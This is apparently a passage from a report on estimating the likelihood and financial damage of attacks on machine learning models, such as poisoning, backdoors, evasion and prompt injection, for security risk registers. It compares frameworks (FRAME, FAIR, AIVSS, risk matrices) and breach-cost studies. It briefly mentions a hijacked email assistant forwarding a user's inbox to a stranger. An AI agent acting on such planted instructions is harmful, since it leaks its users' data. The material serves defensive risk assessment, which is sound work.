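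Each analyst should also give a range, such as one that she is 90% sure contains the true number. An analyst is well calibrated if about nine in ten of her 90% ranges contain the true number and events she gives a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. Many people's ranges are too narrow. The Brier score, a common way to score single forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, so a lower average score is better.

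Nobody can check a forecast of one event every five years within a normal career. But the lender can score its analysts on related questions whose answers it will learn soon, such as how many rings it will catch opening accounts in bulk next quarter, or how many employees will click on a test phishing email. An analyst who does well on these could still be wrong about poisoning, but if her ranges are far too narrow on questions she deals with every week, the lender should widen her range for poisoning too.

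People who know about attacks on machine learning don't necessarily judge their likelihood well. Grosse and colleagues included an invented attack in their questionnaire to see whether participants would notice. Overall, participants rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. Participants who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more worried about the real ones than the others were, even though the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they had encountered a circumvention. The more knowledgeable group may have understood a danger that the others missed, or they may have found the attacks easy to imagine because they had read about them.

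New evidence should then change the estimate by a calculable amount. The lender's range for successful poisoning ran from once in two and a half years to once in 25. Suppose its analysts consider three rates equally plausible, and then learn of the 50 system-years in which ten lenders, detecting one attack in five, found nothing:

| Possible rate per year | Weight before | Chance of finding nothing | Weight after |
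|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 14% | 16% |
| 0.04 | 33% | 67% | 81% |

To get the last column, the analysts multiply each starting weight by the chance of finding nothing, then scale the results so they add up to 100%. The average rate falls from 0.21 to 0.07 a year, which would move poisoning from "occasional" to "rare" on the lender's scale. If the lenders had detected only one attack in 20, the average would fall only to 0.16 and the rating would stay "occasional". The analysts should record the assumed detection rate next to the estimate so someone can redo the calculation when a test gives a better figure.

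### When attackers use AI

An estimate also needs a date for its next revision. Records of conventional threats are better than those of attacks on machine learning, but they can go out of date quickly because attackers now use AI.

Verizon reports that the typical attacker in its data had researched or used AI assistance for 15 documented techniques, and some for 40 or 50. Most of this help was with familiar methods. In the median case of AI-assisted malware development, 55 known malicious programs already did the same thing, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. ENISA similarly found that criminals and state-linked groups used AI in 2025, "although often in a supporting role", according to Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape*.

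AI assistance can make even a familiar attack more likely. It may reduce the labour each attempt takes, allowing more attempts, and it may let attackers act before defenders finish fixing vulnerabilities. TechCentral.ie's *European cyber security watchdog* reports ENISA's finding that attackers use automation to identify vulnerabilities more quickly. According to Verizon, organisations' median time to fully fix a critical vulnerability rose from 32 days to 43, and they fully fixed only 26% of such vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38%.

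Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw. A firm that took 43 days to fix it was exposed for 13 days. If AI tools cut the attackers' time to 10 days, the firm is exposed for 33 days, more than twice as long, although its own security hasn't changed. An estimate based on last year's incidents would not include this increase.

The lender assumed 50 serious ransomware attempts a year, each with a 0.4% chance of success. If both numbers doubled, the likelihood would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 successful attacks a year, or from one every five years to one every 15 months. Both rates fall in the "occasional" band, so a register that recorded only the rating would not show that the expected number of successful attacks had quadrupled.

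Verizon's data ended in November 2025, so its newest incidents were a year old by November 2026. The report warns that the use of AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities was growing in early 2026. If, for illustration, attempts doubled every six months, a rate taken from Verizon's newest incidents would be a quarter of the current rate. The lender could measure the actual growth rate by counting the serious attempts that its filters block each month.

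AI could also weaken the argument that real attackers prefer simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues based that argument on cost, and an AI assistant that did the difficult mathematics would make sophisticated methods cheaper. Verizon found that attackers mostly sought AI help with well-known techniques, which suggests that this hadn't happened on any scale by late 2025, at least for malware. This finding is weak evidence about attacks on models, which Verizon doesn't count separately.

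The lender might therefore review its ransomware estimate every quarter, using its own count of blocked attempts. It might review its poisoning estimate whenever investigators catch a new ring or engineers change how the model learns. It should review either estimate sooner if a new AI tool makes part of the attack noticeably cheaper.

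## Estimating the damage of an attack

The lender's estimate of $250,000 for a poisoned fraud model was fairly easy to make because every stolen payment has an amount. But researchers usually report the effect of an attack on a model as a fall in accuracy, or as the share of altered inputs that fooled it. A manager has to convert these results into money before she can compare them with the cost of three days without payments.

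### The components of loss

Most of the losses from an attack on a model fall under seven headings:

| Component | What to count | Where a figure might come from |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | Money paid out or business refused because an attacker misled the model | The cost of similar mistakes in the past |
| Interruption | Profit lost while the service is down | Profit in a normal hour, less sales that customers make later |
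| Investigation | Staff and outside experts who work out what happened | Hours and invoices from earlier incidents |
| Retraining | Cleaning the data, then training and testing a new model | The last retraining |
| Legal penalties | Fines, compensation and lawyers' fees | Legal advice and cases against similar firms |
| Lost customers | Future profit from customers who leave | Usual profit per customer |
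| A copied model | Sales lost to a rival that uses the copy | Sales forecasts |

Few attacks cause all seven, and some losses continue after the attack ends. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024) gives the example of an insurer that uses models to set its premiums. A successful attack could make the premiums much too low, and the insurer would lose money on those contracts, possibly until they came up for renewal.

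Investigations can also cost more than engineers expect. According to OODA Loop's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks*, IBM's researchers think attacks on a model's behaviour extend the clean-up beyond technical recovery to "trust and governance". For example, a firm that has replaced a poisoned model may still have to review the decisions the old one made. If the old model made 140,000 decisions during the attack and each takes a minute to check, the review takes about 2,300 hours.

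The loss from a copied model is easy to overstate, because the owner still has the original. Suppose a firm spent €2 million developing a model that it rents to customers. If a rival with a copy takes customers who would have brought in €600,000 of profit, the firm's loss is €600,000, not the €2 million it spent on development. A lender that uses its fraud model only internally would lose no such sales, and its risk register may already include any thefts that a criminal uses the copy to plan.

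### Why a fall in accuracy isn't yet damage

Suppose an online retailer uses a model to approve or refuse 10,000 refund claims a day. An attack that makes the model refuse 50 honest claims a day lowers its accuracy by half a percentage point, and so does one that makes it approve 50 false claims. When the model refuses an honest claim, the customer complains and an employee corrects the mistake, which costs the retailer €5. Each false claim it approves costs €200. The first attack therefore costs the retailer €250 a day, and the second costs €10,000.

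*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) accounts for this difference with a cost matrix, a table that gives each kind of mistake its own cost. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) also uses one, with a cost of zero for mistakes that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause. The retailer's matrix would contain €5 for refusing an honest claim, €200 for approving a false one and zero for correct decisions.

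Accuracy tests can also miss a backdoor if the test claims don't contain the trigger. But a large fall in accuracy may do limited damage because staff notice it quickly. If half of all decisions were wrong and staff switched the model off within an hour, the roughly 208 mistakes would cost at most €42,000. The quieter attack, with 50 false claims a day, would cost more than that within five days.

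### Converting errors into money

The retailer can estimate the loss from a stream of wrong decisions as follows:

Loss = decisions per day × share altered × cost per wrong decision × days undetected + recovery

Suppose the attack alters 0.5% of the 10,000 daily decisions, each wrong decision costs €200, and the retailer takes 14 days to notice:

10,000 × 0.005 × €200 × 14 = €140,000

Retraining costs another €60,000, for a total of €200,000. The share altered should include only the mistakes the attack adds. If the model normally approves 20 false claims a day and approves 70 during the attack, the attack has altered 50 decisions a day.

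The retailer would save €70,000 either by halving the time to detection to seven days or by making the model robust enough that the attack altered only 0.25% of decisions. Monitoring and robustness are therefore alternative uses of the same budget, and a firm that looks only at the model may miss the cheaper option. Both also have running costs even if nobody attacks. Staff have to investigate false alarms, and a more robust model may make more mistakes on honest claims.

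The formula assumes that the attack does the same damage every day. Suppose instead that a fraud ring steadily increases its false claims from none to 100 a day over two weeks. The total over 14 days is still 700 false claims, but only 175 of them fall in the first seven days, so halving the time to detection would save €105,000. Faster detection may save very little after a leak. Once a hijacked email assistant has forwarded an inbox to a stranger, the firm can't get the messages back, so it should estimate the damage as a single loss.

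The accuracy of the result also depends on the accuracy of its inputs. The retailer knows how many decisions its model makes, but suppose each of the other three factors in the €140,000 could be half or double the estimate. The loss from wrong decisions could then be from €17,500 to €1.12 million. The extremes are unlikely, because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the retailer should record a range in the register.

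Fraud detection is one of the few fields where researchers already measure some of the quantities needed to estimate damage. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, tested poisoning attacks on two real bank datasets and judged their countermeasure by how much it reduced the amount stolen. *FRAUDability* (2023) reports the money stolen and the time to detection as well as the attacks' success rate. A bank can use such results more easily than a reported fall in accuracy, though it still has to allow for differences between its own customers and those in the study.

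### The Risk Measurement Framework

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, made an early attempt to measure the risk of attacks on models by following an ISO standard. Their Risk Measurement Framework applies ISO/IEC 27004:2016, on measuring information security, to backdoor attacks on neural networks that classify images. Under the standard, an organisation chooses the attributes it needs to know about, measures each one, and combines the measurements, for example by adding them. It then applies decision criteria to produce an indicator people can act on.

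For their case study, Schröder and Breier trained a network to recognise German road signs, as a self-driving car would. They poisoned half of the training data and gave the network no defences, because they wanted to find the greatest possible damage and the least effort an attacker would need. The network's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.06.

Schröder and Breier measured damage with accuracy and three related scores. Precision is the share of images given a label that really belong to it, recall is the share of a label's images that the network finds, and the F1 score combines the two. The average precision, average recall and F1 score all fell from at least 0.94 to 0.02 or less. To calculate the damage, they subtracted each score from one and added the results.

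They report a total of 4.62, but four scores that are each at most one can't add up to more than four. Their published scores add up to 3.89. The choice of measure is a bigger problem than this mistake. The four scores overlap, so the total counts many of the same errors more than once. It also treats all errors as equally harmful, although a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit could kill someone, while one that mistakes a speed limit for a slightly lower one may only annoy the driver behind.

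The framework records the attacker's effort separately from the damage. The attack took 21 steps, where a step is a sub-goal such as choosing a backdoor. Training the network and carrying out the attack took 1,037 seconds (about 17 minutes) on a desktop computer, using 9% of its processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Schröder and Breier couldn't combine these into one number because steps, time and memory have no common unit. They also had no measurements of other attacks with which to compare the 21 steps. They still rated the risk "critical" because they judged that an attacker could do the greatest possible damage to the undefended network with little effort.

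The vehicle industry's security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, avoids the problem of units by using points. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) explains that assessors score the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and window of opportunity that an attack requires, then add up the scores. But someone still has to decide how many points to give a week of work compared with a specialist's help. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) cites criticism from within the industry that the results are inconsistent and often unrealistic, partly because analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. Effort also belongs in the estimate of likelihood rather than damage, because an owner loses the same amount whether the attack took 17 minutes or a year to prepare.

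*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a later framework, covers more kinds of attack but doesn't measure damage in money either. A system's owner rates the severity of different consequences from 0 to 1. The software combines these ratings with the feasibility of each attack and the success rates of similar attacks in published research to give each attack a score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on six real applications and report that the results agreed closely with experts' analysis.

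The lender could use FRAME to decide which attacks on its fraud model to examine first. The lender couldn't compare the scores with its estimate for ransomware, because FRAME rates each attack's feasibility relative to the other attacks on its list. The scores also don't account for how often anyone will attempt an attack. However, if the owner rates the severity of an error at 0.8, the lender can ask her what financial loss that rating represents.

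### What breach-cost studies measure

IBM's annual study of data breaches is a well-known source of damage figures. The Ponemon Institute carries out the research, and IBM pays for it and analyses the results. According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) gives these averages for incidents involving an organisation's own AI:

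| Type of incident | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's answers | $6.07 million |
| Prompt injection | $5.89 million |
| Cloud misconfiguration affecting AI | $5.25 million |
| Malicious models | $4.94 million |
| Model evasion | $4.72 million |
| Compromised applications, interfaces or plug-ins | $4.37 million |

Sources disagree about how costly data poisoning is. Emerging Europe ranks it below cloud misconfiguration but gives no figure, while Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) lists it among the costliest types.

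The study also gives an average cost of about $6 million for breaches in which the attackers used AI, most often to impersonate someone with a deepfake. The lender should count such losses under conventional threats such as password theft, because they don't come from attacks on AI.

The averages for particular attacks are based on few cases. About 126 of the 602 organisations reported an AI incident, and the most common types each accounted for 27% of these incidents. If that percentage refers to organisations, as it did in the previous year's edition, each average in the table comes from at most about 34 organisations. A few expensive breaches could put prompt injection above evasion. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), breaches that targeted an organisation's AI cost $4.46 million on average, almost the same as the $4.44 million for all breaches.

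IBM acknowledges that the sample isn't scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. The researchers didn't test whether firms that declined to take part had different costs, and they believe their sample overrepresents firms with more mature security programmes. The figures come from estimates given in interviews, not from the firms' accounts. Each edition covers a different group of firms, so year-to-year changes may partly reflect who took part. Emerging Europe adds that IBM sells the kinds of security products that the findings favour.

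Even with a perfect sample, the retailer could not use IBM's figures to estimate its losses from false refunds. IBM counts an event as a breach only if it puts personal, financial or confidential records at risk. The average cost of a breach in 2025 consisted of $1.47 million for detection and escalation, $1.38 million for lost business, $1.20 million for the response afterwards and $0.39 million for notifying people. None of these categories covers retraining a model or money paid out because of its wrong decisions. The figures are therefore more useful for estimating the cost of leaked customer records, whether the thief got them from a database or by querying a model.

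According to Baker Donelson, breaches that took more than 200 days to identify and contain cost an average of $5.65 million, compared with $4.32 million for the rest. Some of the difference may arise because large, complicated breaches both cost more and take longer to resolve. A firm that detected the same breach sooner might therefore save less than $1.33 million, which weakens the evidence for spending on faster detection.

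### Rare, very large losses

The average cost of past incidents can badly understate the danger when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large ones make up much of the total. Suppose that out of 100 incidents, 95 cost €50,000, four cost €1 million and one costs €50 million. The average is €587,500, more than ten times the typical loss. A firm with records of 20 of these incidents, chosen at random, has an 80% chance of missing the largest, without which the average is about €88,000.

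The Pareto distribution is a common way to model such losses. It sets the chance that a loss exceeds *x* at (*m*/*x*)^*a*, where *m* is the smallest possible loss and *a* controls how quickly large losses become rare. With a minimum of €50,000, a small change in *a* has these effects:

| *a* | Typical (median) loss | Average loss | Chance of more than €5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | €79,000 | €150,000 | 0.1% |
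| 1.2 | €89,000 | €300,000 | 0.4% |
| 1.1 | €94,000 | €550,000 | 0.6% |

The typical loss hardly changes between the last two rows, but the average almost doubles. Few firms have had enough incidents to tell which row describes them. If *a* is 1 or less, the average is infinite. A real firm's losses are limited, so its average then depends entirely on the largest loss it could suffer.

Breach-cost studies are of little help in estimating the cost of very large breaches. IBM's latest study covered only breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to the finance news site CFO. IBM warns against multiplying its average cost per record to estimate the cost of a breach involving millions of records. For example, multiplying the $192 per customer record that Emerging Europe reports for 2026 by ten million records gives $1.92 billion, a total the study doesn't support.

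A firm can instead record both a typical loss and a severe but plausible one, and look for anything that would limit the severe one. The retailer might stop automatic refunds whenever the day's total is 20% above normal. This would do little to prevent 50 false claims a day, but it could stop an attack that suddenly makes the model approve everything. The firm's own loss also has an upper limit, because it can't pay out more than it has. If it goes bankrupt, its customers and creditors bear the rest of the loss.

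### Harm that the organisation doesn't pay for

Assessors disagree about whether to count harm to customers and bystanders when the organisation won't have to pay for it. The 2018 paper on cost matrices defines cost as potential harm to the organisation that deploys the model, and IBM counts only the breached organisation's expenses. NIST's SP 800-30 also includes harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation.

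One argument for counting only the organisation's own loss is that it pays for its own security, and its board needs to know how much money a countermeasure would save it. Fines and compensation already turn some of the harm to outsiders into costs for the organisation. An estimate of its own costs is also easier to check, whereas an assessor could justify almost any purchase by adding a large figure for distress or lost trust.

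This argument is weakest where the law makes organisations pay for little of the harm they cause. Only 32% of the breaches in the 2025 study led to a fine. Suppose a privacy attack on a hospital's model reveals that a man has a rare disease, and his employer finds a reason to dismiss him. He may never learn how his employer found out, which would leave him unable to claim compensation. In the same study, 45% of breached organisations said they had raised their prices as a result. If those increases cover some of the costs of a breach, the expenses in an organisation's accounts overstate what its owners lose.

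Which attack looks worse can depend on whose losses are counted. Suppose an attacker makes a payment firm's model decline 2,000 legitimate payments. For each declined payment, the firm loses €3 in fees and helpline time, and its customers lose an average of €40 in late-payment charges. The firm's losses total €6,000 and its customers' total €80,000. A manager who counts only the firm's loss would rank this attack below a theft that costs the firm €10,000 and harms nobody else.

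Recording both the firm's loss and other people's losses in the register is better than choosing one, because the board can then see how much of the damage falls on others and decide how much weight to give it. The assessor has to avoid counting compensation twice. If a leak costs customers €300,000 and the firm pays them €100,000 in compensation, the firm's loss is €100,000 and the customers' remaining loss is €200,000. If the assessor cannot justify a monetary figure for injuries or exposed medical records, she can instead record how many people the attack could harm and how badly.

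## Turning likelihood and damage into a ranking

Once every entry in the risk register has estimates of likelihood and damage, a manager still has to rank the entries. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a risk level to each pair of likelihood and damage ratings. The lender's acceptance rule is a three-by-three matrix. Pickering, in *Risk matrices*, lists the usual purposes of a matrix: expressing how serious a hazard is, ranking hazards, justifying a proposal, and showing how much a countermeasure has reduced the risk.

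In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) wrote that risk matrices were popular in fields from highway construction to terrorism analysis, partly because national and international standards had encouraged them. He also noted that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

### How a matrix can reverse two risks

Suppose the online retailer divides likelihood at 0.1 events a year, and damage at €100,000 and €1 million. Two of its risks fall close to the lines:

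| Risk | Events a year | Damage per event | Likelihood band | Damage band | Likelihood × damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 0.09 | €900,000 | Lower | Middle | €81,000 a year |
| Attack on the refund model | 0.11 | €110,000 | Upper | Middle | €12,100 a year |

The ransomware risk and the risk of an attack on the refund model are both in the middle damage band, so the matrix can separate them only by likelihood. It ranks the attack on the refund model higher, even though the ransomware risk is almost seven times as large. The retailer could give both cells the same rating, but the two risks would then tie, and the matrix still wouldn't show that the ransomware risk is larger.

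Narrower bands would limit the error. The middle damage band covers a tenfold range, so two risks in it can differ almost tenfold in damage without the matrix showing it. If each band covered only a doubling, this kind of reversal could occur only between risks that differ by less than a factor of two. But the grid would need many more rows and columns and would lose much of its simplicity.

*Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog article by Eight to Late, says people often assume that a risk matrix's ranking reflects an underlying numerical one. Cox worked out the conditions a matrix must meet for this to be even roughly true. One is that every risk with the top rating should be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. This rules out a top rating anywhere in the lowest likelihood band, because that band includes events so unlikely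 that their expected loss is close to zero.

The lender's table fails this test, so it is a poor way to decide where to spend money first. It sends every severe risk to the board, including an event that would cost $1.5 million but happens once in 10,000 years, an average loss of $150 a year. It lets a risk's owner accept minor damage at any frequency, including 20 losses a year of $40,000 each, which add up to $800,000. The table is still a reasonable way to decide who must approve a risk. The board may want to see the first risk, for example, because one severe loss could threaten the firm.

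Cox's most serious criticism applies when high likelihood tends to go with low damage. In one example, likelihood and damage each run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides both at 0.5, and every risk's two values add up to 0.75. A risk with values of 0.10 and 0.65 gets a medium rating because one value is high, although their product is only 0.065. A risk with values of 0.35 and 0.40 gets a low rating, although their product is 0.14. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one, so a random ranking would be better. Security risks can follow a similar pattern, since firms deal with minor fraud every week and serious break-ins only occasionally.

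*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats another of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. Krisper was developing his own quantitative tool, but readers can check the arithmetic in the example.

Some organisations rate likelihood and damage from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. The ratings are only labels for bands, so multiplying them can give equal risks different scores. If each step represents a tenfold increase, a risk rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for damage has the same expected loss as one rated 3 for both, but the first scores 5 and the second 9. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) reports Douglas Hubbard's broader objection that the scores and weights people choose can be highly subjective.

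### Do matrices suit weak data?

In *What's right with risk matrices?*, the security consultant Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations but argues that they produce timely results in a workshop, keep participants on track and prompt discussion that can be more useful than the rating. He also objects that critics study the matrix in isolation from the inputs people use, much as a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose doesn't reflect how patients take it.

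Even weak data can help rank the retailer's two risks, although a related defence of the matrix is that such data can support only rough bands. If each likelihood could be three times too high or too low, the ransomware risk lies between €27,000 and €243,000 a year, and the risk to the refund model between about €4,000 and €36,000. The ranges barely overlap, so even very uncertain estimates suggest that ransomware is the larger risk, but the matrix discards that information. Both likelihood ranges also cross the line at 0.1, so the ratings depend on which side of it the analysts' best guesses fall.

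Using bands also saves little time. To choose a band that means "once every one to ten years", analysts have to estimate the frequency, so they could write down that estimate instead. People in a workshop can discuss a disagreement between 0.1 and 0.5 events a year just as well as one between "rare" and "occasional".

A matrix works well enough for a first sort, when most risks are far from the boundaries between bands and one is plainly worse than another. It is much less suitable for showing the effect of a countermeasure, the last purpose on Pickering's list. The lender's "occasional" band runs from 0.1 to 1 event a year. At $250,000 an event, a measure that cut the likelihood from 0.9 to 0.15 would save $187,500 a year but leave the rating unchanged, while one that cut it from 0.11 to 0.09 would save $5,000 a year and move the risk into a lower band.

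### Expected annual loss

The last column of the retailer's table lists each risk's expected annual loss, which is the number of events expected per year multiplied by the average damage per event. The lender expects 0.2 poisoning attacks a year at $250,000 each, for an expected annual loss of $50,000. It also expects 0.2 successful ransomware attacks a year and rates their damage as severe, which means each would cost more than $1 million. Its expected annual loss from ransomware is therefore more than $200,000, over four times the figure for poisoning.

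A manager can add these amounts together, which isn't possible with ratings such as "medium". For example, ten risks of $20,000 a year total $200,000 a year. The manager can also compare the amounts with the price of a countermeasure.

Expected annual loss doesn't show how losses are spread over time. Ten $10,000 losses a year and one $10 million loss every hundred years both average $100,000 a year. A firm with $5 million in reserves could treat the first as a running cost, but the second would bankrupt it. The firm therefore also needs to know the chance of a loss it couldn't survive.

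### FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which the FAIR Institute promotes, is a standard way to break down expected loss. It first splits expected loss into the number of harmful events per year and the loss from each. Like SP 800-30, it then splits the number of events into the number of attempts and the chance that an attempt does harm. FAIR has traditionally called this chance "vulnerability", a word that ISO uses differently.

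Analysts who have the evidence can estimate the number of attempts from how often attackers come into contact with an asset and how likely the attackers are to act when they do. They can also estimate the chance of success by comparing the attackers' capability with the strength of the defences.

On the damage side, FAIR separates primary losses, which follow directly from the event, from secondary losses, which result from the reactions of customers, regulators and courts. Secondary losses don't follow every event, so they need a likelihood of their own. The retailer might build its estimate for the refund model like this:

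- Attackers make 2 attempts a year, each with a 5.5% chance of success, for 0.11 successful attacks a year.
- Each successful attack costs €80,000 in false refunds and repairs.
- One successful attack in ten also leads to €300,000 in legal costs, which adds an average of €30,000 per attack.
- The average damage is €110,000, and the expected annual loss is €12,100.

The retailer can divide its ransomware estimate in the same way. If two analysts disagree about either total, they can check whether they differ over the number of attempts, the defences or the lawyers' fees. But FAIR doesn't supply the numbers, and the number of attempts on the refund model is as hard to estimate under FAIR as under SP 800-30.

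### Simulation from ranges

Analysts who are unsure of a number can enter a range and let a computer combine the ranges. They often use this technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, with FAIR, but it works with any calculation of this kind.

Before the lender's analysts saw other lenders' records, they considered rates of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.04 successful poisoning attacks a year equally plausible. Suppose they also think half of successful attacks would cost less than $250,000, and 90% would cost between $50,000 and $1.25 million. They describe the damage with a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that allows for a few very large losses.

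In each trial, the computer picks one of the three rates and uses it to draw the number of attacks in an imaginary year. It then draws a loss for each attack and adds them up. After many thousands of trials, the results would look roughly like this:

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Years with no successful attack | 82% |
| Average loss per year | $86,000 |
| Years with losses above $1 million | 2% |

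The average is well above the $50,000 from the simple multiplication, mostly because a few very expensive attacks raise the average damage to about $400,000.

The last row shows the chance of a very bad year, which expected annual loss does not show. The lender can compare this with its reserves or the limit on an insurance policy.

But a simulation can't correct the estimates it starts from. If every rate the analysts entered was ten times too high, the true average loss is about $8,600 a year, and the simulation will still give $86,000. Running 100 times as many trials would cut the random variation in the result to a tenth, but it wouldn't improve the analysts' estimates. The share of years with losses above $1 million also depends heavily on the shape of the damage curve, which the analysts chose with almost no records of large losses.

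A board may also trust "$86,072" more than a yellow square, which at least looks approximate. The lender should round the result and state next to it that the rate is largely a judgement.

### Severity scores for software and AI agents

Security teams already score many software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a non-profit organisation for incident-response teams, maintains the system, and in recent versions a score of 9 or more is "critical". A manager might be tempted to rank conventional risks by these scores and look for a similar score for attacks on models.

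CVSS measures severity and, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page, "is not a measure of risk". FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) makes the same distinction for the base score. The base score reflects features of the flaw that stay the same wherever the software runs, so a flaw gets the same base score on the lender's payment server as on an empty test machine.

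Users can refine the score with threat metrics, which change over time, and environmental metrics, which reflect their own systems. If they don't, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* uses the most severe values for both groups by default. According to its page, last updated in June 2024, NVD supplies only the base metrics and assumes the worst about any details a vendor withholds. A flaw with no published details therefore gets a 10. This is a sensible precaution for someone deciding what to investigate, but a high score sometimes reflects a lack of information.

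Even a fully refined score has no unit of time or money. Suppose one flaw scores 9 and would lead to 0.01 incidents a year at €200,000 each, while another scores 5 and would lead to four incidents a year at €10,000 each. The flaw that scores 5 has the higher expected annual loss, at €40,000 compared with €2,000.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a similar system for AI, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). An earlier draft, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, covered a wide range of AI systems, with a focus on language models and cloud deployments. The current version, 0.8, concentrates on agents. OWASP released it on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026) in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the security company Spektion still listed it as current in mid-2026.

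According to Spektion, AIVSS combines a flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score, a score for risks from the agent, a threat multiplier and a factor for existing countermeasures. The agent risk score depends on features such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use, according to AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*. A flaw in the lender's chatbot would therefore score higher if the chatbot could move money than if it could only answer questions. Bitton and colleagues had used experts' pairwise comparisons to score the severity of attacks on models before AIVSS, although AI Era calls AIVSS the first vulnerability scoring system specific to AI.

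The result is again a severity score from 0 to 10. The threat multiplier may bring the score closer to the danger a firm faces, but it doesn't turn it into a number of incidents per year. NIST's priorities of 1 to 3, which rank security activities, don't provide that number either. The lender can use AIVSS to decide which of its chatbot's flaws to fix first, and the score may help analysts judge how easily an attack would succeed. Version 0.8 is less useful for the lender's fraud model because that model isn't an agent.

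### How FRAME scores attacks on models

FRAME, the framework by Shapira and colleagues, goes further than a severity score by also accounting for whether an attack would work against a particular system. The system's owner first picks a threat actor, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions. Eleven ask how severe various consequences would be, such as wrong answers on inputs the attacker chooses or exposure of the training data. Another 18 cover conditions that make attacks easier or harder, including how easily the threat actor could alter the training data and what feedback the model returns to them. The last four are about the model, its task, its data and its field. ChatGPT rewrites the questions to suit the system, so the owner doesn't need to be an expert in attacks on machine learning.

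The researchers had already linked nearly 80 variants of attack to the conditions each one needs and the consequences it can have. The software calculates a score for each variant in four steps:

1. **Feasibility.** It multiplies the owner's answers for the conditions the attack needs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It then takes the logarithm of the product and rescales it so that the most feasible attack on the list gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
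2. **Success rate.** It looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published research. If no study matches exactly, it relaxes the criteria step by step and gives looser matches less weight.
3. **Likelihood.** It multiplies feasibility by success rate, separately for digital attacks and for physical ones such as a sticker on a road sign. It then combines the two as the chance that at least one works.
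4. **Score.** It multiplies the likelihood by the impact and by ten.

Suppose four conditions for an evasion attack have values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 1, with a product of 0.1. If the products for all the attacks range from 0.001 to 1, the rescaled feasibility is 0.67. With a success rate of 60%, an impact of 0.8 and no physical version, the score is:

0.67 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2

Separate rules give a score of zero to attacks that the deployment rules out.

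The published formula for impact appears to contain a misprint. It subtracts each severity rating from one and multiplies the results, so a rating of 0.8 would count as 0.2 and worse consequences would lower the score. According to the text, impact should rise with severity, so the formula is probably missing a final subtraction from one.

### The evidence behind FRAME's scores

The success rates come from papers published since 2010 in selected journals and conferences. ChatGPT extracted the details, and the researchers checked 50 random records and found an average accuracy of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%. Only 4% of the records concern attacks on availability, so the estimates for those attacks rest on much less evidence. The rates are also laboratory results, which are limited evidence about a deployed system.

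Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six systems in use at different organisations. Developers and researchers who worked with each system answered the questionnaire and later said whether they agreed with the top-ranked attacks. Three experts in attacks on machine learning then rated the ranking's overall accuracy from 1 to 10:

| System | Threat actor | Top-ranked attack | FRAME score | Experts' rating |
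|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of product reviews | Someone posing as a buyer | Evasion | 5.984 | 9 |
| Malware filter for email | Outsider who can send emails | Evasion | 7.48 | 9 |
| Traffic steering in a mobile network | Infected devices | Backdoor poisoning | 7.0 | 10 |
| Ranking of product photographs | Seller | Evasion | 7.48 | 8 |
| Control of a satellite's beams | Infected devices | Evasion | 7.389 | 10 |
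| Relevance of search results | Seller | Evasion | 5.984 | 8 |

The overall ratings average 9. The experts also rated each of the top five attacks for each system, and these ratings average 9.2 for the accuracy of the scores and 8.9 for the attacks' relevance. The people who worked with the systems also agreed with the rankings, although for the photograph system they endorsed only the top three attacks.

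These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Shapira and colleagues call the experts' agreement independent, but the experts saw FRAME's output before they discussed it, and they filled in one questionnaire as a group. Approving a plausible list is easier than producing one, so a stronger test would have each expert rank the attacks alone, without seeing the scores, and the researchers would compare the lists. The developers had also supplied the severity ratings that helped determine the ranking they were judging.

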